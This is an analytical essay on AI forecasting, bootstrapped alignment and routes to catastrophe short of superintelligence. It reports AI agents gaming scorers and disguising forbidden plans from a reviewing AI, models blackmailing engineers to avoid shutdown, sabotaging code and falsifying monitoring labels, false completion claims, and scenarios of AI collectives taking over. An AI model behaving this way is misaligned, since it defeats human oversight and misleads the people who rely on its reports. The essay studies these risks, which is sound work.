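In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer who also sits on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, checked 18 months of predictions against events. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly, since what they expected within six months tended to happen in six to 18.

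One of the largest misses was on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard maths problems. In August 2025, Todd predicted that the best AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. He was more optimistic than most of the panel. The best AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters also expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies had passed $100 billion by July.

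Experts' forecasts were less accurate for original mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers. Their median estimate was that AI would not solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, by November 2026, less than two years after the survey. Todd did little better, giving a 7% chance that AI would solve such a problem by the end of 2027.

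The panel's spring 2026 forecasts had the same problem almost immediately. The median expert expected METR's time horizon, measured at 80% reliability, to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* cites an earlier finding that experts and superforecasters had also underestimated AI's progress on three older benchmarks. It also reports that superforecasters disagreed widely about how well AI would do on LiveCodeBench Pro, a hard programming test. The most optimistic quarter expected AI to score at least 60% by 2030, and Todd reports that it had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

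Some forecasts were about right or too high. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, ran an open survey about what would happen in 2025. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue, and too high on how much the public would care about AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* explains that the survey was meant to track something like the view of the future in *AI 2027*, so it may have attracted people who already followed AI closely. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

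Progress has been slower than *AI 2027* predicted. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and a preliminary update in July raised that to 75%. The scenario has AI go from fully automated coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027. At 65% of that pace, the takeoff would last about a year and a half, from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect computing power and staff to grow more slowly, which would delay the takeoff further unless AI's own research made up the difference.

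### From benchmarks to superintelligence

Most forecasters have expected AI to progress more slowly than it has, so it seems reasonable to move their dates somewhat earlier. But Todd's list of misses is weaker evidence for this than its length suggests, because many of them have the same cause. AI began to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether that would last. Todd often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. A forecaster who got that one question wrong would have been too low on mathematics, programming and time horizons.

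Todd also blames a mistake about how benchmarks work. When a score is very low, steady progress tends to multiply it, so going from 2% to 4% is about as much improvement as going from 10% to 20%. Someone who expects a score to keep rising by two points will be badly wrong within a year. Forecasters can learn to avoid this mistake, and Todd says his own predictions improved once he had.

Forecasts of superintelligence are harder to correct than benchmark forecasts because there have been no results to learn from, while benchmark results arrive within a year or two. The benchmarks also mostly measure work that a computer can check, where AI has improved fastest. Someone who foresaw the FrontierMath scores might still be wrong about how soon AI will be able to run a company, or how much it will speed up its own development.

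Forecasters have also changed direction more than once. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) tracks the published estimates of well-known forecasters. In 2023 and 2024, they mostly moved their dates for AGI earlier. In 2025, they mostly moved them later, and only Todd moved his earlier. Everyone who changed an estimate between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. Anyone who had worried less because of the later dates in 2025 would have had to reconsider within months.

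### Planning around a median

Suppose preparing for AGI takes 15 years, and a government that expects AGI in 2050 waits until 2035 to start. On the expert panel's figures, there is roughly a 40% chance that AGI will arrive before the work is finished.

Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave a 10% chance that superintelligence would follow human-level AI within two years. The timeline argument treats that interval as extra time to prepare, but someone who waits for human-level AI before starting accepts about a one-in-ten risk of having less than two years. In the AI Futures Project's model, takeoffs that start early also tend to be fast, so no one can count on a long interval to make up for an early takeoff.

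The panel's figures also leave about a 40% chance that AGI will not have arrived by 2065. A government that spent its whole budget assuming AGI would arrive in 2030 could find most of the work obsolete before anyone needed it. The wide spread of forecasts is therefore a poor reason either to plan only for an early date or to do nothing until a late one.

The median is an especially bad guide to whether waiting is safe, because it does not change when the early forecasts become even earlier. If every forecaster who now expects AGI in the 2030s changed their forecast to 2028, the median would still be 2050.

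## Whether earlier AIs can make later ones safe

A long interval before superintelligence helps only if people and their AIs can use the time to solve the remaining safety problems. The fourth step of the timeline argument assumes they can, and much of the case for waiting depends on that assumption. The usual plan is bootstrapped alignment, in which people use each aligned AI to help align the next.

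### One AI helping to align the next

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett outlined this plan in April 2024 in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, a thread of short posts on the Effective Altruism Forum. He argued that judging work is usually easier than producing it. A driver who can't repair an engine can still tell whether the car starts. Similarly, people should be able to tell when an AI slightly smarter than they are behaves badly, and adjust its rewards in training to correct it. Once they have aligned that AI, it can help them align a smarter one, and so on. Barnett thought this process could plausibly continue to indefinitely higher levels of intelligence, and wouldn't necessarily break down at any physically realistic level.

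He also thought developers had made a good start. After dozens of hours of testing, he considered GPT-4 more law-abiding, thoughtful and ethical than a large fraction of humans, even in thought experiments too strange to have appeared in its training data. He granted that GPT-4 might be hiding different motives, but thought the simpler explanation was that alignment generalises well. These views made him less inclined to support heavy regulation of AI.

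Christiano gives the plan some support in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, where he says that AI will be able to greatly speed up alignment research by the time it can double the pace of AI research. The help would then arrive at about the time it is needed. But he agrees with Yudkowsky that the problem would remain, since AIs may do no better than humans at solving it. Speeding up research would not help if neither humans nor AIs could find a solution.

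Christiano is also less sure than Barnett that the process could go on indefinitely. He compares training an AI to breeding animals, and imagines the smartest friendly humans continuously and carefully breeding people for friendliness. He thinks this would plausibly break down, but only very far beyond current human abilities. That might be enough for the timeline argument if the AIs found a more reliable method before then.

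Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) examines both sides and focuses on what he calls an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product). This is an AI that can safely do every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. It is no harder to build than an aligned superintelligence, so if people could work out how to build the superintelligence by themselves, they could also build the MVP. If they couldn't, they might still manage to build the MVP and use its help to work out the rest.

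Carlsmith expects AI to become capable of expert alignment research soon enough to help. An AI able to escape human control could probably also do this research, and would eventually need to, because it would want its own successors to share its goals. So somebody will probably have a capable enough AI before anyone loses control of one. He is less confident that people will be able to get AI to do the research safely, or that they will do enough of it in the time available. He thinks humanity has "a real shot", but finds failure worryingly plausible.

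### Checking the work

Yudkowsky and Soares reject the plan in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They allow that AI could help researchers study the inner workings of other AIs, but they think researchers could understand a dangerous mind without knowing how to make a safe one. In their view, an AI clever enough to solve the whole problem would be too clever to trust until somebody had already solved it, so the plan could not get started.

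People would also have to recognise a good solution when an AI proposed one. Christiano reads Yudkowsky as denying that they could. He calls this view "probably wrong and clearly overconfident", arguing that checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every field of research and development. But Carlsmith notes that human experts still disagree about which existing alignment research is any good.

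Carlsmith thinks some kinds of research are harder to check than others. Some projects aim to improve a number, such as how often a model lies on a test, and anyone can see whether it has improved. Others resemble ordinary science, where researchers test claims by experiment or proof and have a good record of settling disputes. Conceptual research, such as judging whether a safety plan would work on an AI that doesn't exist yet, is much harder to check. People can only think and argue about such questions, as in philosophy, where disagreements persist for centuries.

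Christiano's rule therefore fits experiments and proofs better than conceptual research, and Carlsmith expects safe superintelligence to require some of both kinds of work. But he suspects people can build the expert-level helper mostly through experiments. The helper could then run a huge number of experiments on ways of checking harder work. For instance, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data, then ask physicists from other fields to reproduce them with the AI's help. If some way of working with the AI reliably led those physicists to the right answers, it might also help people judge alignment research beyond their own expertise.

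People also judge work by its source. Carlsmith describes a detective who believes Bob's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because Bob probably couldn't invent such a story. A superintelligence could, so the same details would be much weaker evidence from one. An AI's research can likewise look convincing because it is right or because the AI is good at sounding convincing, and the second explanation becomes harder to rule out from the research alone as AIs become more capable.

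### Errors that nobody notices

An AI can mislead people without intending to. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a process in which human researchers and copies of Agent N estimate the probability that Agent N+1 is scheming, or covertly pursuing a hidden goal. If the risk looks low enough, developers deploy Agent N+1, which then helps assess Agent N+2. The paper argues that these assessments could be disastrously wrong even if none of the agents doing the research is scheming.

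Developers train AIs to produce research that human reviewers approve of. This removes the mistakes reviewers notice but leaves the ones they miss. AIs may also make mistakes that would hardly occur to a person. An AI doing research might name a file "scheming_test.py", for example, and so reveal to the model being tested that it is in a test. Reviewers would also have far more research to check, because AIs can produce it so quickly.

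Combining results can also cause errors, even when each paper reports its own correctly. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give some evidence that the next AI is not scheming, but that all rely on the same theory of how AIs behave. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose scheming starts out as likely as not, and each paper halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the odds fall to 1 to 1,024, a probability of about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is false and all ten papers are worthless as evidence. If it is false, the chance of scheming is still 50%, so the total risk is about 5%, roughly fifty times the first estimate.

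Small risks also build up when each AI assesses the next. If each assessment has a 95% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that ten in a row are right is about 60%. Later AIs might improve these odds by catching earlier mistakes. But AIs that share training data and methods may miss the same mistakes, and a misaligned AI would have little reason to report that its predecessor had approved it by mistake.

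Science normally corrects its errors through further testing. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, an idea physicists later abandoned after experiments and a better theory. Bowkis and colleagues warn that alignment researchers can't count on the same process, because a mistaken assessment could lead developers to release a dangerous AI before anyone discovers the error. Collier's hope that gradual progress would allow several attempts therefore depends on people being able to tell when an attempt has failed.

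### Weak supervisors and strong students

In 2023, OpenAI published a test of whether a weak supervisor can train a stronger AI. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the superhuman AI. They first trained the small model on correct answers. It then labelled new examples, making many mistakes, and they trained the large model on those labels. They also trained a copy of the large model on correct answers to see how well it could do with perfect supervision. Their measure of success was:

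performance gap recovered = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (best possible score − supervisor's score)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the copy trained with perfect supervision 90%, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that imitated its supervisor, mistakes included, would recover none of it.

On 22 sets of language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its supervisor was only about as capable as GPT-2, a model from 2019. Changing the training to favor GPT-4's own confident answers raised this to nearly 80%. On chess puzzles, students sometimes recovered over 40% when the supervisor was only slightly weaker, but they recovered almost nothing with the weakest supervisors. Results were worst when the models had to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, with students usually recovering only about 10% of the gap. Developers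 rely on such predictions when they train chatbots to behave well.

Burns and colleagues also tested bootstrapping, putting two models of intermediate size between the smallest and the largest and having each model label examples for the next. On chess, where supervision had worked much better across small gaps in model size than large ones, this substantially improved the results compared with having the smallest model supervise the largest directly. In early experiments it helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all on predicting preferences.

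Greenblatt cited these results in a reply to Barnett. He argued that, by Barnett's reasoning, GPT-2 should be able to oversee GPT-4 through a series of intermediate models, and that the study had found this doesn't work. He thought the chain might do better if every model in it were aligned and capable enough to reason carefully about what people would want if they knew more. But he did not think GPT-4 met that standard, and he expected the chain to fail even if every model met it.

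The study is good evidence against relying only on labels passed up a chain of models. It is weaker evidence against Barnett's argument, in which an aligned AI would help people judge its successor, because the small models in the study could only label examples. In other respects the test was too easy. The large models had been trained on a great deal of text by people far more able than the small supervisors, so they already had the knowledge that the training had to draw out, and had it in human terms. A superintelligence might know things that no human has written down. It would probably also be good at predicting what people believe, and so might learn to repeat human mistakes more readily than GPT-4 learned to repeat a small model's.

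### AI agents as alignment researchers

In more recent experiments, AI did the alignment research itself. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the weak-to-strong problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. The task used chat preferences, the kind of task on which OpenAI's students had done worst. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

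The success did not carry over to a real product. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems, the score rose by half a point, which could easily have been chance. They suspect they applied the method badly, since they tried only one simple way of drawing out the model's preferences. But they also found that the agents tended to exploit features specific to the models and data they were given.

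The agents cheated as well. They could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they found the correct answer to a question by changing only that answer and checking whether the score rose. On a programming task, they ran the code they were supposed to be judging. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, and when they closed one loophole, the agents found others.

In a later study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, invented facts and telling users what they want to hear. For each one, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours devising ways to train a small model and measuring the results on several benchmarks. The best methods also improved behaviour on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and still worked on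 models up to 4.7 times as large. When the agents had only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. It was therefore still important for people to choose a varied set of tests.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each proposing a method. The agents overtook the best human proposal after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the agents, because the people could not test or revise their ideas and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But an agent cost about $4 an hour and a human researcher $150, so a company could afford many more attempts by agents.

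The same study includes the closest thing so far to one link in Barnett's chain. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on a test of its alignment, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. The best attempt used only about 2,400 training examples.

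The link was very short, since the two models were two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or about seven weeks of progress at the rate Epoch AI estimated in September. Sonnet 5 was also working to improve its score on the same kind of test that supplied the final result, and that test covered only the ten known problems. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks. They also point out that agents have no benchmark to measure their progress against when a problem is new or was too minor in weaker models for anyone to have built one.

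A monitor found cheating in 39 of the study's 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these cases an agent had resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance, but in eight it had tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the AI that reviewed its proposals. Chen and colleagues caution that these agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection. The low rate of discovered cheating is therefore little reassurance about an AI that tries hard to hide it.

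People could still understand all of this work. Wen and colleagues found that understanding and verifying the agents' solutions took them far less time than devising the solutions would have, as Barnett's first premise predicts. They expect that if developers reward AIs only for results, some of the ideas will eventually become hard for people to verify. No one has tried to align a superintelligence, or tested whether people could still spot a bad method when the AI that devised it understood the subject far better than they did.

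### Whether good behaviour carries over

Bootstrapping also requires training that works in unfamiliar situations, since training can't cover everything an AI doing research will encounter. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied older Claude models that sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional dilemmas to avoid being shut down. Training the model on thousands of examples in which an AI resisted very similar temptations reduced the rate of misbehaviour on the test only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained the values behind its choice, the rate fell to about 3%.

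Training on a different kind of example worked better still. In these conversations, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. Although the AI never faced a dilemma itself, its misbehaviour on the test fell almost to zero. This training used about one twenty-eighth as much text as the best training on near-copies of the test, and the model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. The quality of the advice was crucial. Training on an early draft of the data, from before Claude had revised its answers to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how it should act and why), gave a misbehaviour rate of 19%.

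In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well, which cut its rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. They also found that such gains lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. This is encouraging for bootstrapping because it suggests developers can teach principles that an AI will apply to cases it has not seen. But 19% is still far too high for an AI that would help decide whether its successor is safe.

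A good score on the test can also be misleading, because training on similar dilemmas can remove the behaviour developers are watching for while leaving most of the underlying problem in place. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas much like those in the test, and its rate of blackmail fell almost to zero. But Kutasov and colleagues found that in situations very different from those dilemmas, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

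*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) showed that two models can go through the same alignment training and end up with different values, depending on which documents about their intended character they were trained on beforehand. A method that made one AI trustworthy might therefore fail on a successor with a different training history.

Training can also teach an AI to please whoever grades its work. Carlsmith notes that models already play to the biases of their human judges and cheat on programming tasks to get better scores. An AI alignment researcher with these habits might tell its supervisors what they want to hear about its successor.

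The first AI in the chain must be trustworthy before people can rely on it to check later ones, and the evidence from current models is mixed. In 2025, Carlsmith thought it quite unlikely that existing models were scheming, and doubted that alignment research requires an AI with long-term goals of its own. But an AI can be unreliable without scheming. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible programming tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task 29% of the time. Anthropic has also described cases in which leading models from several developers sabotaged code and falsified labels meant for monitoring other AIs.

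A scheming AI could also do damage by holding back. Reviewers may be able to reject bad research, but they can't easily tell when an AI has kept a good idea to itself. Carlsmith thinks it's possible to get useful work even from a scheming AI if people can check the results very thoroughly, but he calls the prospect scary and would look for another plan first.

### Competition for AI labour

Trustworthy AIs that can do research will make little difference to safety if companies assign nearly all of them to making AI more capable. Capability research is easier to automate than safety research, because a benchmark usually shows at once whether an idea has worked, and AI is already speeding up some of it. Carlsmith calls fast AI labour on capabilities combined with slow human labour on safety "a recipe for disaster", unless safety turns out to need very little work.

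Commercial incentives may help somewhat. A company that wants AI to discover drugs or plan its business also has to learn to judge work that no simple score can measure, and the same methods could help with alignment. But Carlsmith points out that companies might automate AI research first and turn to biology only when their AIs were already dangerously capable. He adds that a mistake about whether an AI is safe might be impossible to undo, while one in a drug project usually wastes time and money.

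Even if AI speeds up both capability and safety research, safety can fall behind. Suppose that, at human speed, the next generation of AI would take a year to build and a year to learn to align. If AI makes capability research ten times as fast and alignment research three times as fast, the new system will be ready in about five weeks, but learning to align it will take four months. The developer must then hold the system back for nearly three months or go ahead without knowing how to align it. Chen and colleagues expect a gap of this kind. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took only half an hour to test. But some failures may appear only after an AI has worked for days, and researchers might need many such runs to measure them.

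Christiano's point that AI will also speed up alignment research is therefore reassuring only if alignment research speeds up about as much as AI development, or if developers are willing to wait. Carlsmith thinks extra time would still be extremely valuable even after AI had automated alignment research. He also thinks it unwise to count on alternatives such as a long global pause or alignment turning out to be unexpectedly easy, so he wants people to try very hard to automate alignment research.

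Much of that effort has to come before AIs can help. Alignment is a young field, with few experts and few examples of excellent research for an AI to learn from. Carlsmith worries that talk of handing the problem to AIs will make people complacent about the work they still have to do themselves, especially before alignment research is automated. If people wait for capable AIs before working on alignment, those AIs will have less good research to learn from, and fewer people will be qualified to judge what the AIs produce.

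## Dangers that do not require a godlike AI

The first step of the timeline argument is that early AIs will be far from superintelligent. This supports waiting only if such AIs are also fairly safe. People have caused many disasters with ordinary intelligence, and several writers have described how AIs no cleverer than people, or clever at only one thing, could cause a catastrophe.

### Strength in numbers

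Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, asks in his Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* what would happen if AIs with roughly human abilities worked together to overthrow humanity. He assumes they want to do so and leaves their reasons for other essays.

Karnofsky's argument starts from the fact that training a model takes far more computing power than running it. If the first human-level AI arrives around 2036, he calculates from another researcher's cost estimates that its developer could use the computing power that trained it to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That many copies would equal 5–10% of the world's working-age population and more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces. The copies could then earn money to rent more chips, or find ways to fit more copies on the same chips, until there were billions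 of them. He compares them to a vast population of highly skilled people on another planet who can reach Earth only through the internet. He thinks that if those people wanted to bring down civilisation, everyone on Earth should worry.

In the Second Thoughts essay, Newman suggests that such a group of AIs might be several times as productive as the same number of equally intelligent humans, because AIs don't get tired, may be able to share memories directly, and can duplicate any colleague whose expertise is in short supply.

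Godlike AI is AI that humanity as a whole could not resist. A large enough group of copies might meet that definition even if each copy were no more capable than a good accountant. Showing that no single early AI is godlike therefore doesn't show that they aren't godlike as a group.

Karnofsky considers some obvious objections. He thinks a large population of AIs would probably find a way to protect itself if people tried to switch off the servers. AIs belonging to rival companies and governments would not help if they joined the others. There would probably be warning signs, as there are before civil wars, but people can go from peace to fighting quickly once they see a chance of winning.

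These replies depend heavily on AIs with different owners taking the same side, which is the least certain part of the scenario. A bank's AI and a fraudster's AI have opposing jobs, but they might be copies of the same model and share whatever hidden faults its training left. Having many owners is therefore less protection than having many independently trained models.

The intrusion into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 provides some evidence about AIs acting together. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, stresses that a whole group of agents carried it out. He writes that they behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective", attacking targets nobody had asked them to attack and sacrificing themselves for the group's success. He fears that within six to twelve months, a similar group could do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The agents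 were OpenAI's, and Amodei runs a competitor, but he says that less severe incidents have happened at Anthropic too. The agents all came from one company and were working on one task, so the incident does not show that AIs from rival companies would unite against people.

### Institutions that no longer need people

People could also lose control without any AI trying to take it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments and markets serve people reasonably well because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these institutions can't function without people. The second reason is easy to underestimate because we have never seen the alternative. For over a century, about 60% of US economic output has gone to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. States need taxpayers, officials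 and soldiers, and officials and soldiers can refuse orders.

If AI does all this work better and more cheaply, the institutions will need people less. Elections might continue, but a government would lose less by ignoring voters. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that rely on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can become less responsive to them.

Competition would drive the change. A company that insisted on human managers would lose customers to one that didn't, and a state that insisted on human generals might fear its neighbours. At first, people could be richer than ever, living on dividends or a basic income, while making fewer and fewer of the decisions. Later, AI-run businesses might outbid people for land and energy. In a simplified model in the paper, wages rise for a while and then collapse before AI has automated every task, so rising wages would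 be poor evidence that all was well.

Attempts to fix one institution can weaken another. If governments tax AI profits and share out the money, citizens will depend on the state for income while the state stops depending on them for revenue. This could happen even if every AI did exactly what its owner asked, so aligning each AI would not be enough to prevent it.

The scenario requires AI that can outcompete people at almost all kinds of work, institutions that adopt it, and a public that fails to stop them in time. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička disputes the assumption about the public. He objects that all the feedback in such scenarios makes matters worse, as if society would slide towards disaster without serious opposition. In the history of technology, people have organised, resisted and changed course.

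Recent events give Jedlička some support. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, writes that a broad voter backlash against AI and data centres partly defined the US midterm elections of November 2026. But Kulveit and colleagues had anticipated the objection. They expect companies that profit from AI to use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion. The voters of 2026 also still did most of the work and paid most of the taxes. A backlash may be much less effective once a government no longer needs their work or taxes, so people who want to resist have a reason to do so early. Jedlička himself doesn't find the prospect of resistance comforting, because he thinks the mere expectation of very advanced AI could cause major social conflict before the AI arrives.

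Someone might also take power deliberately. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) points out that even dictators depend on supporters who can abandon them. A ruler whose soldiers, police and officials were all obedient AIs would not have that weakness. An elected leader could use such a workforce to stay in office, and a company could use one against the state.

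For this to work, the AIs must be able to do those jobs, which for soldiers and police requires good robots as well as good software. They must also obey reliably, so successful alignment would make this danger worse if the wrong people gave the orders. Even if bootstrapped alignment succeeded with every generation of AI, one person could still end up in charge of everybody else.

The group would also need a large advantage over its rivals. MacAskill and Moorhouse show how a small lead could become one if growth itself keeps speeding up. Suppose the size of an economy after t years is e^(t²), and one group is a year ahead on the same path. Its economy is larger than its rival's by a factor of:

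e^((t+1)²) / e^(t²) = e^(2t+1)

The ratio is about 20 after one year and about 150 after two. With ordinary exponential growth, e^t, it would stay at about 2.7. The calculation assumes that the follower can't catch up by copying the leader. The close race between OpenAI and Anthropic suggests that no company yet has that kind of lead.

### Software that is good at one dangerous thing

The three scenarios so far involve AI that can do most of what people do. In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021), John Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, argues that much narrower software is dangerous enough. He uses "savant" for software that greatly exceeds people in only one or a few domains, such as a pocket calculator or a program that predicts how proteins fold. A superintelligence must by definition excel at biotechnology along with everything else, so he reasons that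 extraordinarily capable biotechnology savants must come first. Malicious people could use them to start a pandemic long before any AI tried to.

The definition rules out savants arriving after superintelligence, but it does not quite prove that they will arrive first, because a single system could in principle acquire all its abilities at once. AI's uneven progress so far makes that unlikely, so Sotos's order of events is much more plausible.

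Sotos also argues that the danger comes from what an intelligence can control. Stalin was not a superintelligence, but with the Soviet security apparatus behind him he could kill a million people in two years, which he could not have done in Switzerland.

To estimate how much risk a superintelligence would add, Sotos imagines N people who are each able to end civilisation and who each have an independent probability P of doing so in any year. When P is small, the median time until someone does it is approximately:

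0.69 / (N × P) years

If 3,000 people each have a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the median time until one occurs is 231 years. Adding a superintelligence exactly as dangerous as one of these people shortens it by 28 days. With 30,000 people, the median is 23 years, and adding the superintelligence shortens it by less than seven hours.

These results depend on treating a superintelligence as no more dangerous than one biologist. Sotos also considers a superintelligence with a 5% chance of ending civilisation each year, making it as dangerous as about 50,000 of the people in his example. Adding it to the first 3,000 would cut the median from 231 years to about 13. He answers that a world in which 50,000 people have this ability is nearer and more probable than murderous software, but that is a forecast about biology, which his equation cannot support.

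Sotos has another argument for giving superintelligence a low priority. If people alone create a 99% chance of collapse within 20 years, a superintelligence can add at most one percentage point. But if people reduced that chance to 10%, as he wants, a superintelligence could add up to 90 points. His priorities could still be right, because many of the safeguards against people would also work against a superintelligence. At first, it would have only the laboratories, weapons and networks that people had already built, and it could do less harm if those were well protected.

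### Would institutions stay in control?

Barnett is more hopeful in the thread where he defends bootstrapped alignment. He thinks that probably no individual AI will ever be strong enough to overthrow the world's governments by surprise. He expects AIs with goals of their own to campaign for legal rights and work in exchange for property. Both sides gain from trade, so even unaligned AIs might leave people better off. He compares them to genetically engineered humans, who might eventually become cleverer than everyone else but would probably work within existing institutions. He also expects governments to regulate AI strictly without much prompting, since he thinks they overregulate most technologies.

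Two commenters in the thread accepted part of this. Owen Cotton-Barratt agreed that a surprise takeover of the world was not so likely, but thought the possibility deserved serious precautions. Greenblatt endorsed that reply and named synthetic biology, the field that worries Sotos, as a technology that governments regulate too little.

Barnett's picture is plausible, because people already live alongside states and corporations far more powerful than any individual, and the law mostly restrains them. Whether it could restrain AIs as well depends on several conditions.

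The argument depends on AIs remaining divided. Barnett's claim that no individual AI could overthrow a government does not address Karnofsky's worry about hundreds of millions of them. The comparison with engineered humans is also weakest here. Engineered humans would take about twenty years to grow up and would begin as a small minority, so society would have time to adjust, whereas a company can copy an AI as many times as its chips allow.

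Trade can benefit both sides and still leave one of them without enough to live on. Suppose an AI-run company will pay someone $10 for a day's work, but other AI-run companies have bid the price of a day's food and heating up to $20. That person is $10 better off than without the job, but still can't afford both food and heating. People who own land or shares, or who receive public support, would be safe as long as the courts and the government protected them. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that governments will keep protecting people they no longer need.

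The AIs Barnett describes would also acquire property and influence legally, which is one way people could lose their own influence in the gradual scenario. Barnett minds this less than most people would, because he thinks the interests of unaligned AIs are comparable in moral value to those of humans, and he is happy to give such AIs some control over the future. Part of the disagreement is therefore about whose interests count, which forecasts cannot settle.

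Institutions also need time to respond. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the past century's events happening ten times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. AI advisers could help leaders think faster, but elections, trials and treaty negotiations would still take about as long as they do now.

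Finally, no small group should be able to control most of the AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse want democratic countries to share the data centres and the essential parts of the chip industry, and many parties to have access to the most advanced AI. Such wide access conflicts with Sotos's concern, because giving more people the best biological software could increase the number able to cause a catastrophe. Developers can reduce the conflict by offering AI widely but blocking dangerous requests, if their filters work.

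### Decisions that could not wait

In November 2026, Anthropic decided that its filters for detecting dangerous requests were not good enough. Johnson quotes Amodei as saying that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, its most advanced, until it could improve these "misuse classifiers". It had also limited its own employees' use of a frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was separately delaying the training of its next-generation model by at least six weeks and moving more than 100 people from model-building teams to safety and security work. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the training delay.

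These decisions do not measure how dangerous the models are, because Anthropic was judging its own products and was under pressure. A coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, had just declared that it was not a safe AI lab. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% after the announcement, so looking cautious may not have cost it much. But holding back a finished product usually means giving up revenue, and Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, opposes stopping AI development altogether. Anthropic wanted to keep building AI, yet it had concluded that models well short of superintelligence needed better safeguards before the public could use them.

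Newman also sets his deadline long before any godlike AI. He wants people to be able to manage systems smarter than themselves by the time intermediate superintelligence begins. AI's advantage will be modest then, but it can still defeat a safeguard, just as an embezzler only has to be slightly better at accounting than the auditor.

Newman hopes the messy period that follows will give people practice and "wake-up calls", meaning misbehaviour serious enough to make governments act but not too serious to recover from. People can learn from that practice only if their safeguards are already good enough to keep the early mistakes small. The deadline may also come sooner for some skills than for others, so anyone who waits until AI is better at almost everything will be late for the skills it masters first. AI already rivals the best mathematicians, and it could outdo the people who defend computer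 networks well before it can run a company.

These dangers are reason enough not to ignore AI for now. If even one of the four scenarios is plausible, AIs far short of godlike could do enormous harm, and some of the relevant systems already exist. But someone can accept all four scenarios and still want to work on early AIs first and leave superintelligence for later. Sotos recommends roughly that. He would spend first on savants and on protecting whatever they could be used to attack, and considers worries about superintelligence "at most secondary, and possibly superfluous".

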